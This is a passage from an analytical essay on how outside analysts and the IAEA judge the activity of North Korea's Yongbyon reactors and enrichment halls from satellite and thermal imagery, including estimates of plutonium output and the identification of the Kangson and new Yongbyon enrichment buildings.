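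The agency put the longer stop, in late September and early October 2023, at "up to 26 days". It probably used that wording because an analyst can date a stop only by the last image that shows the reactor running beforehand and the first that shows it running again. The time between those images is the longest the stop can have lasted, and the actual stop may have been several days shorter.

At least some outsiders misread that stop. In early October 2023 the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, citing a South Korean government source, reported that the reactor had stopped and that North Korea might be about to extract plutonium from its fuel. The IAEA did not describe the stop as refuelling. The operators probably changed the fuel the following year. According to NK News, Grossi reported in November 2024 that the reactor had restarted in mid-October after a shutdown of about 60 days, which the agency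 judged long enough to refuel it.

Refuelling takes weeks because the operators have to discharge thousands of fuel rods and load new ones. During the 2005 shutdown, it took from the end of March to June, by North Korea's account. Sixty days is somewhat quicker, though not implausible for operators who have done it several times.

Later activity at the Radiochemical Laboratory supports the agency's conclusion. Grossi said in March 2026 that the laboratory had processed fuel from the 5 MWe reactor between January and September 2025, according to Sabah's *UAEA* (2026). Burkhard and Bridges note that the agency based this partly on the steam plant and partly on occasional deliveries of chemicals. If the operators unloaded the reactor in August to October 2024, the fuel would have had at least three months to cool before reprocessing began. The evidence for reprocessing also comes from images,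 but it concerns coal, steam and chemicals rather than river water, so an error about the outfall would not have produced it.

### When the 5 MWe reactor stopped in 2018

Open-source and official accounts of 2018 differ by months. *38 North* thought more than once that year that the reactor might already have stopped, while the IAEA dated the last signs of operation to shortly before December:

| Period | Open-source reading | Official reading |
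|---|---|---|
| February to April 2018 | 38 North: steam without visible outflow in February, and a possible shutdown by 30 March | UN Panel of Experts: interruptions of a few days in each month, probably for maintenance |
| 31 July 2018 | 38 North: probably off, with a weak flow removing leftover heat | IAEA: interrupted operation only from mid-August |
| Mid-August to late November 2018 | 38 North, from an image of 2 November: unlikely to be operating | IAEA: not in continuous operation |
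| December 2018 to June 2021 | Beyond Parallel: no strong heat pattern in any usable image from December 2018 to May 2019 | IAEA: no indications of operation from early December 2018 to early July 2021 |

The spring readings are fairly easy to reconcile. The panel judged that the reactor ran through the spring, apart from interruptions too short for the operators to unload the fuel. 38 North may have seen one of these interruptions on 30 March, or it may have missed an outflow below the waterline. In either case, its suggestion of a lasting shutdown was probably wrong.

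The November judgement is harder to reconcile with the IAEA's dates. 38 North based it mainly on the weak flow from the old outfall pipe. The reservoir had also fallen considerably by 2 November, and silt and sand had filled the channel to the ELWR's pump house. The judgement is compatible with the IAEA's dates if the 5 MWe reactor was running on and off and was off on the day of 38 North's image.

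But the IAEA may have mistaken pumping for operation. If the operators stopped the reactor in August and occasionally ran water through the system while they rebuilt the river works, the outflow would have looked intermittent until they finished. The end of November would then mark the last pumping, and the reactor could have stopped up to three and a half months earlier. The agency's dates still deserve more weight, because it probably had many more images than 38 North did. But it has not published the signs it relied on, and a difference that long would affect estimates of plutonium production.

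Beyond Parallel later described a hiatus at both reactors and the Radiochemical Laboratory between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un's summits in Singapore (12 June 2018) and Hanoi (27–28 February 2019). It suggested that the hiatus probably followed from the commitments made in Singapore. The thermal images could not have established the hiatus, because none from July, August or September 2018 was free enough of cloud and Beyond Parallel did not examine October. The dates therefore come mainly from the IAEA and the UN panel.

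The dates don't fit the diplomatic explanation especially well either. The IAEA reported that the 5 MWe reactor ran for two months after the Singapore summit before its operation became irregular. Trouble with the cooling works could explain the irregular months, and the IAEA judged the later shutdown long enough for the operators to have refuelled the reactor. The summit may still have influenced North Korea's decision to leave the reactor off, but the images can't show its reasons.

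Beyond Parallel also wrote that stronger heat patterns after the Hanoi summit suggested a restart of all operations at Yongbyon, but its own images don't support this for the reactors. The patterns that strengthened in spring 2019 were at the Radiochemical Laboratory, while neither reactor showed a strong pattern in April or May. The 5 MWe reactor did not restart until July 2021.

### Whether the ELWR ran in the winter of 2025–26

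Burkhard and Bridges judged that the ELWR was operating on 5 December 2025. According to the press account *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea*, the IAEA reported in August 2026 that the reactor had resumed operating only at the end of April, after a hiatus. Together with Grossi's statement of November 2025, this suggests one shutdown of nearly nine months, with the pumps running in winter while the plant was idle.

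A statement by Grossi between those two accounts makes a single long shutdown unlikely. On 2 March 2026 he told the board there were signs that the light water reactor was continuing to operate after a shutdown between August and November 2025. Sabah reported this in Turkish, and Kumar (2026), in *IAEA chief says N. Korea continues uranium enrichment, voices 'serious concern'*, covered the same speech. The November restart matches the dates Burkhard and Bridges took from their images.

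The best explanation is therefore that the ELWR stopped twice. The first stop began around 8 August 2025, the last day with visible outflow, and ended in November. If the reactor restarted with the steady flow of 24 November, that stop lasted about 108 days. The second began around or after Grossi's March statement and ended in late April, so it probably lasted no more than about two months. It would resemble the stop of about 30 days that began in mid-March 2024. Bruce Songhak Chung's reading of melted snow and ice near both pump stations in early 2026 also fits this explanation, since the reactor would have been running then.

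Alternatively, the IAEA may have decided between March and August 2026 that the winter's flow had come only from pumps, but nothing in the press accounts of the August report suggests that it withdrew its earlier judgement. Grossi's remark in Seoul in mid-April that operations at the light water reactor had risen also makes more sense if the reactor had run through the winter, even if it was off that week. Pumping without operation is possible, since the operators ran water through the plant for at least three months in 2019 without starting the reactor. If they did the same that winter, Burkhard and Bridges, Chung and the agency all mistook pumping for operation, which would be a serious failure of the method.

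Burkhard and Bridges were probably right about the restart, although their 5 December image alone could not rule out a pump test. The IAEA's agreement in March adds less certainty than it may seem to, because the agency probably dated the restart from the same outflow. However, it may also have had more images, including some showing a long stretch of open river or steam in colder weather.

### What US and South Korean officials have said

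US officials have sometimes been more definite in public than the IAEA. In January 2014 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that North Korea had restarted the 5 MWe reactor. His statement agreed with 38 North's assessment from the previous autumn, which South Korea's defence ministry had declined to treat as certain.

In February 2016 Clapper went further and said that the reactor had run long enough for North Korea to begin recovering plutonium from its fuel within weeks to months. Outside analysts looking at visible-light images from that period had thought the reactor was idle or running only intermittently at low power. Signs of reprocessing appeared that spring, in line with Clapper's forecast. He did not say what his assessment was based on. He may have had better evidence of the reactor's activity than the analysts, or he may have learned of preparations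 at the Radiochemical Laboratory.

South Korean officials have said less about the reactors. In March 2019 the National Intelligence Service assessed that the enrichment plant at Yongbyon was running, and the IAEA agreed. Their assessment was useful because the plant has no river outfall and showed no strong heat pattern in Beyond Parallel's images. In late December 2023, a week after the IAEA reported warm water at the ELWR, Defence Minister Shin Won-sik said he expected the reactor to be operating normally by about the summer of 2024. The IAEA found it running only intermittently that summer, though it ran for most of the following year.

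Joint statements to the IAEA's board usually repeat the agency's own findings. In March 2026 the United States spoke there for itself, Japan and South Korea, and cited Grossi's latest report and his November statement for the "continued operation" of the 5 MWe reactor (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *Trilateral Statement*, 2026). The European Union's statement that September began by thanking Grossi for his latest report (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 6*, 2026). These governments may know more than they say, but a reader can't count statements that cite the agency as separate evidence.

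### How much agreement is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks a reactor is equally likely to be running or idle, and then sees water at the outfall. Suppose also that water is visible on 90 per cent of days when the reactor is running and on 30 per cent of days when it is idle, because operators sometimes run the pumps for other reasons. Water is then three times as likely to be visible if the reactor is running, so the analyst should put the chance that it is running at 75 per cent.

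If three more groups each had independent evidence of the same strength, the chance would rise from 75 per cent to about 99 per cent, or odds of 81 to 1. But if all four are looking at the same stream of water, the chance stays at 75 per cent however many of them agree. These percentages are only illustrations. Much of the agreement about Yongbyon lies between these two cases, because the groups buy images from different days but usually interpret them by the same rules.

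A second analyst can still catch the first one's mistakes. Another report makes it easy to correct the dates that 38 North apparently mixed up for the ELWR's outflow in 2024–25, and someone who knows the site's drains may recognise waste water that a newcomer would attribute to a reactor. Comparing images from different days can also show that one was taken during a short shutdown, but none of these checks will expose a mistaken rule that all the analysts share.

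Agreement between observers is stronger evidence when they rely on different physical effects. Steam from the turbine hall and a temperature difference within the river both make a pump test unlikely, as they did in the autumn of 2021. Reprocessing after a long shutdown provides a later check on whether the operators changed the fuel. North Korea's announcements and photographs are also evidence, though biased. Burkhard and Bridges wrote in December 2025 that a new building at Yongbyon was increasingly likely to be an enrichment plant, and photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit the following June showed centrifuges inside. That was a success for outside analysis, but it tested how analysts interpret a building and its equipment rather than a river.

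Analysts could test their reactor rules without access to Yongbyon by using nuclear power stations elsewhere. Many of these take their cooling water from rivers, and their operators publish when they run and at what power. Someone who had not seen those records could sort several years of images into running days and idle days, then check the results against the records and count the errors. The results would not transfer perfectly to Yongbyon, because most of those stations produce at least ten times as much heat as the ELWR and far more than the 5 MWe reactor, and their operators have no reason to hide an outfall. The test could still replace guesses such as the 30 per cent above with measured error rates.

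## From "running" to running days and plutonium

A satellite image shows a reactor at one moment, but an estimate of plutonium needs the number of running days over months or years. Analysts label each clear image "running" or "idle" and then infer what probably happened between images. If two successive images both show cooling water, they usually count the whole interval as running. If one shows water and the next doesn't, the reactor stopped at some unknown point between them.

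Two accounts of the ELWR's shutdown in spring 2024 give different restart dates. According to the IAEA, the reactor was off for about 30 days from mid-March and ran intermittently from mid-April. Daily NK, using Maxar images, put the restart in late April and cited white foam visible on 27 April where the water entered the river. Both could be right, since a reactor that runs intermittently may be off when a satellite passes.

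### The gaps between images

The CISAC study that 38 North published in 2019 had roughly one image every 16 days, as did the set that Ha and colleagues reviewed. Coverage was much denser when the ELWR was starting up, with Lewis and Schmerler having 58 images from ten weeks in late 2023, or about one every 1.25 days.

If an analyst has one clear image every ten days, a three-day shutdown has a three in ten chance of appearing in an image. In general, the chance is the length of the shutdown divided by the interval between images, and a shutdown at least as long as the interval always appears. With one image every 16 days, the analyst would see fewer than one in five three-day shutdowns.

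An analyst can miss most of the short stops and still get the number of running days about right. Suppose the reactor stops ten times in a year, for three days each time, and the analyst sees about three of the stops. If each image represents the ten days around it, three idle images give 30 idle days, which is the correct total.

That is only the average, and in a given year the analyst might see one stop or five. For a reactor that runs 85 per cent of the time, 36 images a year give a standard error of about six percentage points, or 22 days a year. Over three years the standard error falls to between three and four points, because overestimates and underestimates in different years partly cancel.

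Some errors don't cancel out. If a summer flood shuts the reactor down for three weeks while clouds hide the site, and the analyst assumes the reactor kept running, the count of running days will be 21 too high, which is about the size of the sampling error for the year. Pumping while the reactor is off also raises the count, and more images won't correct that error.

### Plutonium per day of heat

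The usual estimate of how much plutonium a reactor has made is:

M ≈ k × P × D

M is the mass of plutonium in grams, P is the reactor's thermal power in MWt, and D is the number of running days. For a reactor like the 5 MWe reactor, k is about 0.8 to 0.9 grams of plutonium per MWt-day. One MWt-day is the heat from one megawatt sustained for a day.

The value of k follows from the physics of the fuel. Fissioning about a gram of uranium releases one MWt-day of heat. In natural uranium, for every ten atoms that split, about eight atoms of uranium-238 become plutonium. Uranium and plutonium atoms weigh nearly the same, so each gram of uranium fissioned leaves a little over 0.8 grams of plutonium.

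A reactor makes less plutonium per MWt-day the longer its fuel stays in, because some of the plutonium splits or absorbs further neutrons. Physicists measure fuel use by burnup, the heat each tonne of fuel has produced. Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, gives about 42.4 kg of plutonium for a 50-tonne core at 1,100 MWt-days per tonne, or 0.77 grams per MWt-day. Kang puts the burnup of the fuel North Korea unloaded in 1994 at 600 to 700 MWt-days per tonne, so 0.8 to 0.9 grams per MWt-day is reasonable for fuel that stays in for a few years.

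Such estimates were also uncertain even with inspectors in the country. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, estimated that the 1994 fuel held 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg, depending on how the operators had run the reactor and for how long. The IAEA had wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core, which could have shown how long the fuel had been there. North Korea offered samples only after the rods were in the storage pond, when nobody could tell where each had come from, and the agency refused them.

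### The 5 MWe reactor at two powers and two duty rates

Kang assumed that the reactor ran at 20 MWt, below its nominal 25 MWt, with a duty rate of 70 per cent from 2003 to 2007. The IAEA's count of stops in the year to August 2024 gives a higher duty rate of about 85 per cent, if the eleven short stops lasted three days each and the long one lasted the full 26 days. The table uses 0.85 grams of plutonium per MWt-day.

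| Power | Duty rate | Running days a year | Plutonium a year | Plutonium in fuel irradiated from July 2021 to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MWt | 70% | 256 | 4.3 kg | 13.5 kg |
| 20 MWt | 85% | 310 | 5.3 kg | 16.4 kg |
| 25 MWt | 70% | 256 | 5.4 kg | 16.9 kg |
| 25 MWt | 85% | 310 | 6.6 kg | 20.5 kg |

Burkhard and Bridges give a range of four to six kilograms of plutonium for the whole reprocessing campaign of 2025, calling it reasonable "for this aged reactor". The annual figures agree well with that range. But if the operators loaded the campaign's fuel before the restart of July 2021 and left it in until the shutdown of August 2024, it was in the reactor for about three years, and the formula gives two to five times as much.

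Burkhard and Bridges may have been thinking of a year's production, or the laboratory may have processed only part of the fuel. A partial campaign seems less likely, since this one lasted about eight months and the IAEA thought a five-month campaign in 2021 suggested a full batch. The reactor may instead have run well below its nominal power. It would have had to average between about 5 and 9 MWt on the days it ran to make only four to six kilograms in those three years.

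That is low, but the reactor has a history of underperforming. In a 2014 presentation, the Institute for Science and International Security put its nominal power at up to 25 MWt and said the actual power was less. Kang's burnup figures for the 1994 fuel imply an average of roughly 11 MWt over the eight years after the reactor started in 1986, including days when it was off.

The power is therefore often a larger source of error than the day count. The two matter about equally in the table, where raising the power from 20 to 25 MWt adds 25 per cent and raising the duty rate from 70 to 85 per cent adds 21 per cent. But an analyst with enough images can narrow the duty rate to within a few points. The same images don't narrow the power, which could plausibly be anywhere from perhaps 5 to 25 MWt. At an 85 per cent duty rate, that range gives about 3 to 14 kg of plutonium by mid-November 2026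 for the fuel that has been in the reactor since October 2024.

US intelligence once estimated the reactor's power at 30 MWt from overhead photographs and environmental sampling, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea*. North Korea later told the IAEA that it had designed the reactor for 25 MWt. The Wisconsin Project treats the two figures as close, which they are for peak power, but they are a much weaker guide to the reactor's average power. US analysts at the time estimated its output at about two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, while Albright thought in 1994 that it could make enough for one.

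### Could the river reveal the power?

Calculating a reactor's power from its heat balance requires both the flow and the temperature rise of the cooling water. An image of the outfall is a poor guide to the flow because it shows the stream's width but not its depth or speed.

Even a good measurement of the flow wouldn't be enough to work out the reactor's power, because the operators may leave the pumps at the same setting at half power and full power. The flow can at best show which cooling system is in use. 38 North's *Growing Activity at North Korea's Experimental Light Water Reactor* (2023) suggested that a small discharge from the ELWR's secondary outlet came from the system that removes decay heat. But the reactor had not started, and 38 North thought the discharge came from a test of that system. A small flow can therefore come from a reactor that has just stopped or one that has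 never run.

Temperature is more useful because, as long as the pumps run at a steady rate, the temperature rise is proportional to the power. An analyst with a series of sharp thermal images could therefore see the power halve or double without knowing the flow. This would improve on a count of running days, since it would show whether the reactor spent a winter at steady power or kept slowing down.

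Calculating a reactor's power from the rise in water temperature also requires the flow rate. A rise of about 3 °C could mean 6 MW if half a cubic metre of water flows past each second, or 25 MW if two cubic metres do, and at 25 MW the reactor would produce four times as much plutonium. Images taken while a pipe lay in an open trench might show its width, but the speed of the water would still be a guess.

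Inspectors could avoid the problem by sampling the reactor's graphite. Natural graphite contains traces of boron, and boron-10 absorbs neutrons far more readily than boron-11. The longer the reactor has run and the higher its power, the less boron-10 remains, so the ratio of the two isotopes shows how many neutrons have passed through the sampled spot and how much plutonium formed in the fuel beside it. Kang simulated samples from 200 places in a quarter of the core and calculated a total of 42.84 kg of plutonium, within about 1 per cent of the full simulation's 42.39 kg. Both figures come from simulations, but the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had earlier found the general method accurate at the American plutonium reactors at Hanford.

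The method needs no operating history, but someone has to enter the reactor and drill out samples. It also gives only the total plutonium produced since 1986 and can't divide it between batches. In Kang's simulation, the boron ratio near the centre of the core had already fallen to about a seventy-fifth of its natural value. The reactor has run for years since then, so inspectors would probably need to measure titanium, which Kang says is the better indicator after heavy use.

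### What the ELWR could produce

Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea*, combined a model of a possible ELWR core with satellite observations of the cooling-water outlets. They found that the reactor could make up to 20 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year if its fresh fuel contained 1.75 per cent uranium-235 or less. That is at least three times the usual annual figure for the 5 MWe reactor. Power stations of this type normally use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent.

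Fuel with lower enrichment contains more uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235 that splits, so more neutrons go into making plutonium. The longer plutonium-239 stays in the reactor, the more of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which makes the material harder to use in a weapon. An operator who wants electricity leaves the fuel in for a year or more, while one who wants weapons-grade plutonium takes it out early and has to refuel more often.

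Refuelling a light water reactor normally means shutting it down and opening the vessel, so the operators' choice should affect the river. According to Open Nuclear Network's summary of the same title, producing 20 kg would require very rapid core exchanges, and modelling based on the multi-week outages seen so far suggests up to 15 kg. If the operators changed the fuel after every 120 running days and took 40 days each time, the reactor would run three-quarters of the time, reducing 20 kg to 15 kg.

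According to the summary, the length of cycles and the frequency of outages could help show what the reactor is for. Satellite images are well suited to tracking both. An analyst with one clear image every ten days would miss most three-day stops but would have about four images of a 40-day stop.

A long stop matters for estimating plutonium only if the reactor was refuelled during it. The ELWR's first five months of running, followed by the stop in spring 2024, are roughly what a short plutonium cycle would look like. The IAEA thought them consistent with commissioning, and they probably were, since any new reactor stops for checks and repairs. But an analyst can't tell these explanations apart from the water at the outfall alone, and would also have to look for fuel leaving the building.

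Steady running wouldn't rule out weapons work either. The operators could put pieces of uranium called targets into the core, where the ordinary fuel would supply the neutrons. Burkhard and Bridges point out that the operators could remove and replace the targets without a long shutdown. The reactor could also make tritium, a form of hydrogen that raises the yield of a warhead. Park and Glaser (2024), in *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production*, calculated that a core loaded all at once could produce 48 to 82 grams, enough for two to four new boosted warheads. Neither use would change the look of the outfall much.

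Other estimates of the ELWR's plutonium production are similar. Arms Control Wonk, a blog on nuclear weapons policy, quotes Hecker's estimate of 10 to 15 kg a year with short cycles and reports Albright's estimate of up to 20 kg with targets. These estimates start from North Korea's own figure of 100 MWt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reactor's real power is half that, it makes roughly half as much plutonium.

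### Seventy per cent of a year, at an unknown power

The IAEA estimated that the ELWR operated for about 70 per cent of the time between August 2024 and August 2025. This estimate, equal to about 256 days, is the most precise public figure for either reactor's running time that year. Burkhard and Bridges quote it but say that the amount of plutonium cannot be determined without knowing more about the reactor's power.

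Over 256 days, the reactor would have made about 15 kg of plutonium at 100 MWt, nearly 8 kg at 50 MWt and about 3 kg at 20 MWt. These figures assume 0.6 grams per MWt-day, a fair rough value for the ELWR because fuel with more uranium-235 makes less plutonium for the same heat. Burkhard and Bridges think that the reactor probably didn't reach full power and may have made several kilograms, which would fit an average of roughly 20 to 50 MWt. An error of ten percentage points in the 70 per cent of days running would change any of these results by only a seventh, so the uncertainty about power matters more.

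Analysts don't agree on what the reactor was doing on those days. 38 North still interpreted the intermittent discharge as testing in January 2025. Operators testing a reactor raise its power in steps and often hold it low for weeks, so the average could be far below 100 MWt. Grossi said that November that the same reactor had been in "stable operation" until early August. That would mean a higher and steadier average power, but he gave no figure.

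The 70 per cent itself may be too high. The agency has not published how it calculated the number, but it probably relied mainly on the outflow. If so, it would have counted any day when the operators ran the pumps without the reactor as a running day. In summer it would have had little other evidence, because there was no ice or vapour to show that the water was warm.

It is also unclear where the plutonium is now. The stop that began in August 2025 lasted about three months, long enough for the operators to have changed the fuel, though nobody outside North Korea has reported seeing them do so. If they did, the old fuel would have needed several months in a storage pond before reprocessing. Burkhard and Bridges say it is unknown whether North Korea can separate plutonium from this fuel, which is probably uranium oxide, a ceramic, rather than metal.

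## Enrichment halls, an electrical load read from its cooling equipment

North Korea makes highly enriched uranium, its alternative to plutonium, in buildings that have no outfall for analysts to watch. In an enrichment hall, thousands of centrifuges spin a uranium gas to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The hall resembles a data centre more than a reactor because it draws electricity from the grid, turns nearly all of it into heat and sheds that heat through cooling units on or beside the building.

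38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) describes enrichment plants as much harder to monitor from satellite images than reactors, because the buildings have fewer distinctive features and fewer visible signs of operation. North Korea built its first enrichment hall at Yongbyon inside an old fuel rod factory, starting in the summer of 2009, soon after the inspectors had left. Seen from above, the hall was 120 metres long and 15 metres wide, with a new blue roof. The plant became public knowledge in November 2010, when North Korean officials showed it to Siegfried Hecker's delegation.

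### How much heat a hall gives off

The officials told the delegation that the hall held about 2,000 centrifuges and could do 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. An SWU measures the effort of separating the two kinds of uranium, and a plant's electricity use is roughly proportional to it:

average power = SWU per year × kWh per SWU / 8,760 hours

Modern commercial centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. North Korea's machines looked like an older Pakistani design and probably use more, and the building also needs power for air conditioning and for heating the uranium. The last column of the table is therefore based on a guess of 200 kilowatt-hours per SWU.

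| Plant | Capacity (SWU a year) | Power at 50 kWh per SWU | Power at 200 kWh per SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One older hall at Yongbyon | 8,000 | 45 kW | 180 kW |
| Both older halls | 16,000 | 90 kW | 365 kW |
| Both older halls and the 2021–22 annex | 20,000 | 115 kW | 455 kW |
| New hall of 2024–25, if full | 37,000 | 210 kW | 845 kW |

The annex's capacity comes from *Yongbyon Enrichment Plant* (Lewis, Pollack and Schmerler, 2021), which assumes 1,000 more centrifuges of the same type. The last row starts from the IAEA's estimate that the new hall has room for 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. It assumes that each cascade holds 330 centrifuges, as Hecker's team estimated for the first hall, and that they are no better than those of 2010.

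The largest of these figures is about a thirtieth of the 5 MWe reactor's 25 MW of heat and less than a hundredth of the ELWR's nominal 100 MW. The two older halls together give off about as much heat as the 5 MWe reactor's fuel does between an hour and a day after shutdown.

A building's heat is also a poor guide to how much weapons material it makes. Lewis and colleagues and 38 North estimated that one older hall could produce 40 to 47 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, and 38 North reckoned that 47 kg would be enough for two crude weapons. The 5 MWe reactor gives off more than a hundred times as much heat as the hall but makes at most about 7 kg of plutonium a year.

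### The cooling units on the older plant

Centrifuges need clean air and a steady temperature, so analysts have watched the older plant's cooling units. In cold weather the units gave off visible vapour, and over the years they stained nearby roofs. The IAEA included the units' operation among its indications that the plant had been running from early 2012.

The first hall had three cooling units. In 2013 North Korea began building a second hall beside it and added three more units, but put them too close to the building. Frost and stains on the roof showed that moisture from the units was condensing there. In 2014 North Korea installed three replacements beside the first hall's units before removing the badly placed ones. According to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center’s UEP May Not Be Operating* (2021), the operators apparently chose this order to keep the centrifuges running.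 Two months earlier, 38 North had been less sure, writing that moving the units might have occasionally interrupted work in the second hall.

North Korea permanently removed one of the first hall's units in 2020. It removed the other five between 25 August and 1 September 2021. Lewis and colleagues counted six removals that September, but 38 North's count of five is better supported, because its image from 25 August shows five units.

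A working cooling unit doesn't prove that a plant is enriching uranium. 38 North thought the operators would very likely keep the air conditioning on even when the plant was idle, to protect the centrifuges. Centrifuges can also spin without any uranium in them, so the building may produce heat without enriching anything.

Melted snow on the roof can be more specific evidence. Operators heat the stations that feed uranium into the centrifuges only while the plant is running, so melted snow above those stations is better evidence of enrichment than melted snow above the halls.

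If the plant has run at full capacity since 2012, it should have needed 300 to 400 transfers of uranium cylinders, and workers should have replaced 200 to 400 worn-out centrifuges a year. 38 North saw no sign of either and suggested that the plant may have produced less than its capacity allowed. But there were long gaps between its images, and North Korea may have hidden the deliveries. The plant would also need only three to five full cylinders a year if it used a larger type, though procurement records suggest it used the smaller one.

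### Was the plant running in 2021 and 2022?

The removal of the five units started a dispute about whether the plant was still working. 38 North judged in September 2021 that it was unlikely to be operating "if no other means for cooling is in place". It suggested that North Korea might be installing a better system or that the old units might have worn out. Such equipment usually lasts 15 to 20 years, and bad weather or an unsteady power supply can shorten that.

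Lewis and colleagues read the same removal as part of an expansion. Workers had cleared about 1,000 square metres of ground next to the plant and begun to wall it in, much as they had in 2013. More centrifuges would need more cooling. The two assessments are compatible, because a plant can stop operating while its owners enlarge it, although Arms Control Association's *North Korea Rachets Up Nuclear, Missile Activities* presented them as a disagreement.

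The real conflict is with the IAEA, which wrote in its report for the year to August 2022 that there were "ongoing indications" that the plant had continued to operate after the removal, "possibly using an alternative cooling system". It did not say what the indications were. It was also slow to state this view publicly. Grossi mentioned the new annex in his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of November 2021 and in his March 2022 statement of the same title, but in neither did he say whether the plant was running.

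The load is small enough to make the IAEA's explanation plausible. The plant does need some cooling, since even 45 kW would warm the air in one hall by 1 °C about every five minutes, if the hall is 6 metres high and its walls and floor absorb no heat. But ordinary air-conditioning equipment can handle a few hundred kilowatts. The operators could have put that equipment indoors, and from October they could have drawn in cold outside air. The loss of all visible cooling is therefore only weak evidence that an enrichment hall has shut down, though it is strong evidence for a reactor.

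It is also unclear whether the plant was running before the removal. Beyond Parallel concluded from thermal images taken in March and April 2021 that enrichment was continuing and might have increased slightly in April. 38 North also saw signs of continued operation that April, including what could have been new support equipment. But by June the IAEA was reporting that the plant was not enriching uranium, according to a note in 38 North's history of the plant. The IAEA's report of 27 August 2021 described indications "for a period of time" that the plant was not in operation, although vehicles were still coming and going. The agency gave no dates, so the stop may have begun after Beyond Parallel's last image on 14 April. If it began earlier, the roofs were warm that spring even though the plant was idle.

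The same doubt affects Beyond Parallel's assessment the following winter. From images of 27 January and 4 February 2022, Beyond Parallel judged that the plant was occupied but not necessarily operational. It attributed some snowmelt on the roofs to their dark colour, their sheltered position and people working inside. It expected a running plant to melt snow much faster and more evenly, and to produce the stronger heat patterns it had seen in March 2021. The comparison with March 2021 works only if the plant was running then.

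That same month, *Satellite Images Suggest Operations Resumed at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Plant* (Baik and Lee, 2022) reported the opposite view from Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, who assessed that the plant's buildings were in operation. 38 North drew a similar conclusion from that winter's melted snow, but Heinonen wrote for it at the time, so this probably isn't an independent judgement. The UN Panel of Experts later assessed that the plant had run continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024.

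If the panel was right, Beyond Parallel's longer series of Landsat images is a test of what thermal images can show about an enrichment hall. Beyond Parallel found a strong heat pattern at the plant in twelve months between January 2022 and March 2024, and a weak pattern or none in fourteen. Sorted by season, the results look like this:

| Months | Strong pattern | Weak pattern or none |
|---|---|---|
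| December to February | 0 | 8 |
| March to November | 12 | 6 |

Heat from centrifuges should be roughly constant all year and stand out most against a cold winter landscape, but the patterns appeared only when the sun was stronger. In morning sunlight of 500 watts per square metre, the roofs of the two older halls receive about 1.8 MW, five times the highest estimate of the heat produced inside them. Landsat was therefore mostly recording sunlight on dark roofs, and both the strong and the weak patterns reveal little about the centrifuges.

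The plant was probably running by February 2022. Given the IAEA's judgement, it likely ran for much of autumn 2021 too, but nothing published rules out a pause of several weeks while the operators changed the cooling.

### How outsiders identified Kangson

Outsiders long suspected that Kangson held a second enrichment plant. The IAEA's 2022 report gave three reasons for the agency's interest in the site. The buildings stand inside a security perimeter. North Korea built them before the Yongbyon enrichment plant, which fits the order in which the agency thinks the enrichment programme developed. Kangson also "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon plant.

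The agency did not list those characteristics. Cooling and power supply are the obvious candidates, but neither would be conclusive. The security perimeter is even weaker evidence, since North Korea guards many military factories.

Some analysts doubted the evidence from the outside of the buildings. A study by the RAND Corporation and South Korea's Asan Institute assumed that Kangson had 8,000 centrifuges. 38 North replied in 2021 that the site lacked the features of a plant that size, and noted that Hecker also had doubts.

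Photographs from inside did the most to settle the question. In September 2024 North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges at an unnamed site. That November Grossi told the IAEA's board that the pictures were consistent with Kangson's main building and its new annex. The match was an inference, but it was based on the centrifuges and the shape of the rooms, which cooling units could not have shown. By August 2026 the agency was reporting indications that the annex had begun operating that January, according to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge*.

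### How outsiders identified the new hall at Yongbyon

North Korea began constructing a new building at Yongbyon in December 2024 and finished the outside in May 2025, according to the IAEA report described in The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. The agency was already saying the building might be an enrichment plant.

That autumn, cooling equipment strengthened the suspicion. *Fresh Imagery Shows Yongbyon Expansion as Suspected Enrichment Plant Moves Toward Outfitting*, Particle's brief summary of a 38 North article, mentions six units outside the building that looked like heat exchangers. 38 North took these and the recent work around the building as a sign that the operators were probably fitting out the inside. Six units had also served the two older halls, but many kinds of factory need heat exchangers, so the units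 alone could not identify the building.

Power supply has been less useful. 38 North thought that possible temporary power units had supported early operations at the older plant, and it followed their movements in images from 2014 to 2017. An enrichment hall that draws a few hundred kilowatts needs only the kind of transformer that serves a medium-sized workshop, not a conspicuous substation or a new high-voltage line.

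By April 2026 Grossi had said that the new building was similar to Yongbyon's existing enrichment halls and that its external features suggested a significant expansion of capacity, according to BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026). He had also told the IAEA's board that it resembled Kangson. Photographs of Kim's visit that June showed cascades on both floors, and the IAEA confirmed the building's identity by comparing them with images of its construction. The construction images probably helped because a building's inner walls and columns are visible before the roof is added.

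The outside evidence could not show what was installed. Even with the photographs, the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges are in each cascade, how well they perform or how much they run, according to Financial News (2026). Measuring the building's heat would not help much, because a full hall of efficient machines and a quarter-full hall of inefficient ones could give off the same 210 kW.

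North Korea has since enlarged the older plant again. The extension went up in about six weeks from mid-September, according to The Korea Times, and Grossi called it externally complete in November 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security found in satellite images that it was mainly one large hall with no dividing walls. The institute suggested that North Korea might use the hall to make weapons-grade uranium, but also listed other possible uses, including making low-enriched uranium, research and support for the existing halls, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea’s Yongbyon nuclear complex expansion raises weapons-grade uranium fears*. Grossi did not say what the extension was for.

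## AI data centres compared with reactors as sources of heat

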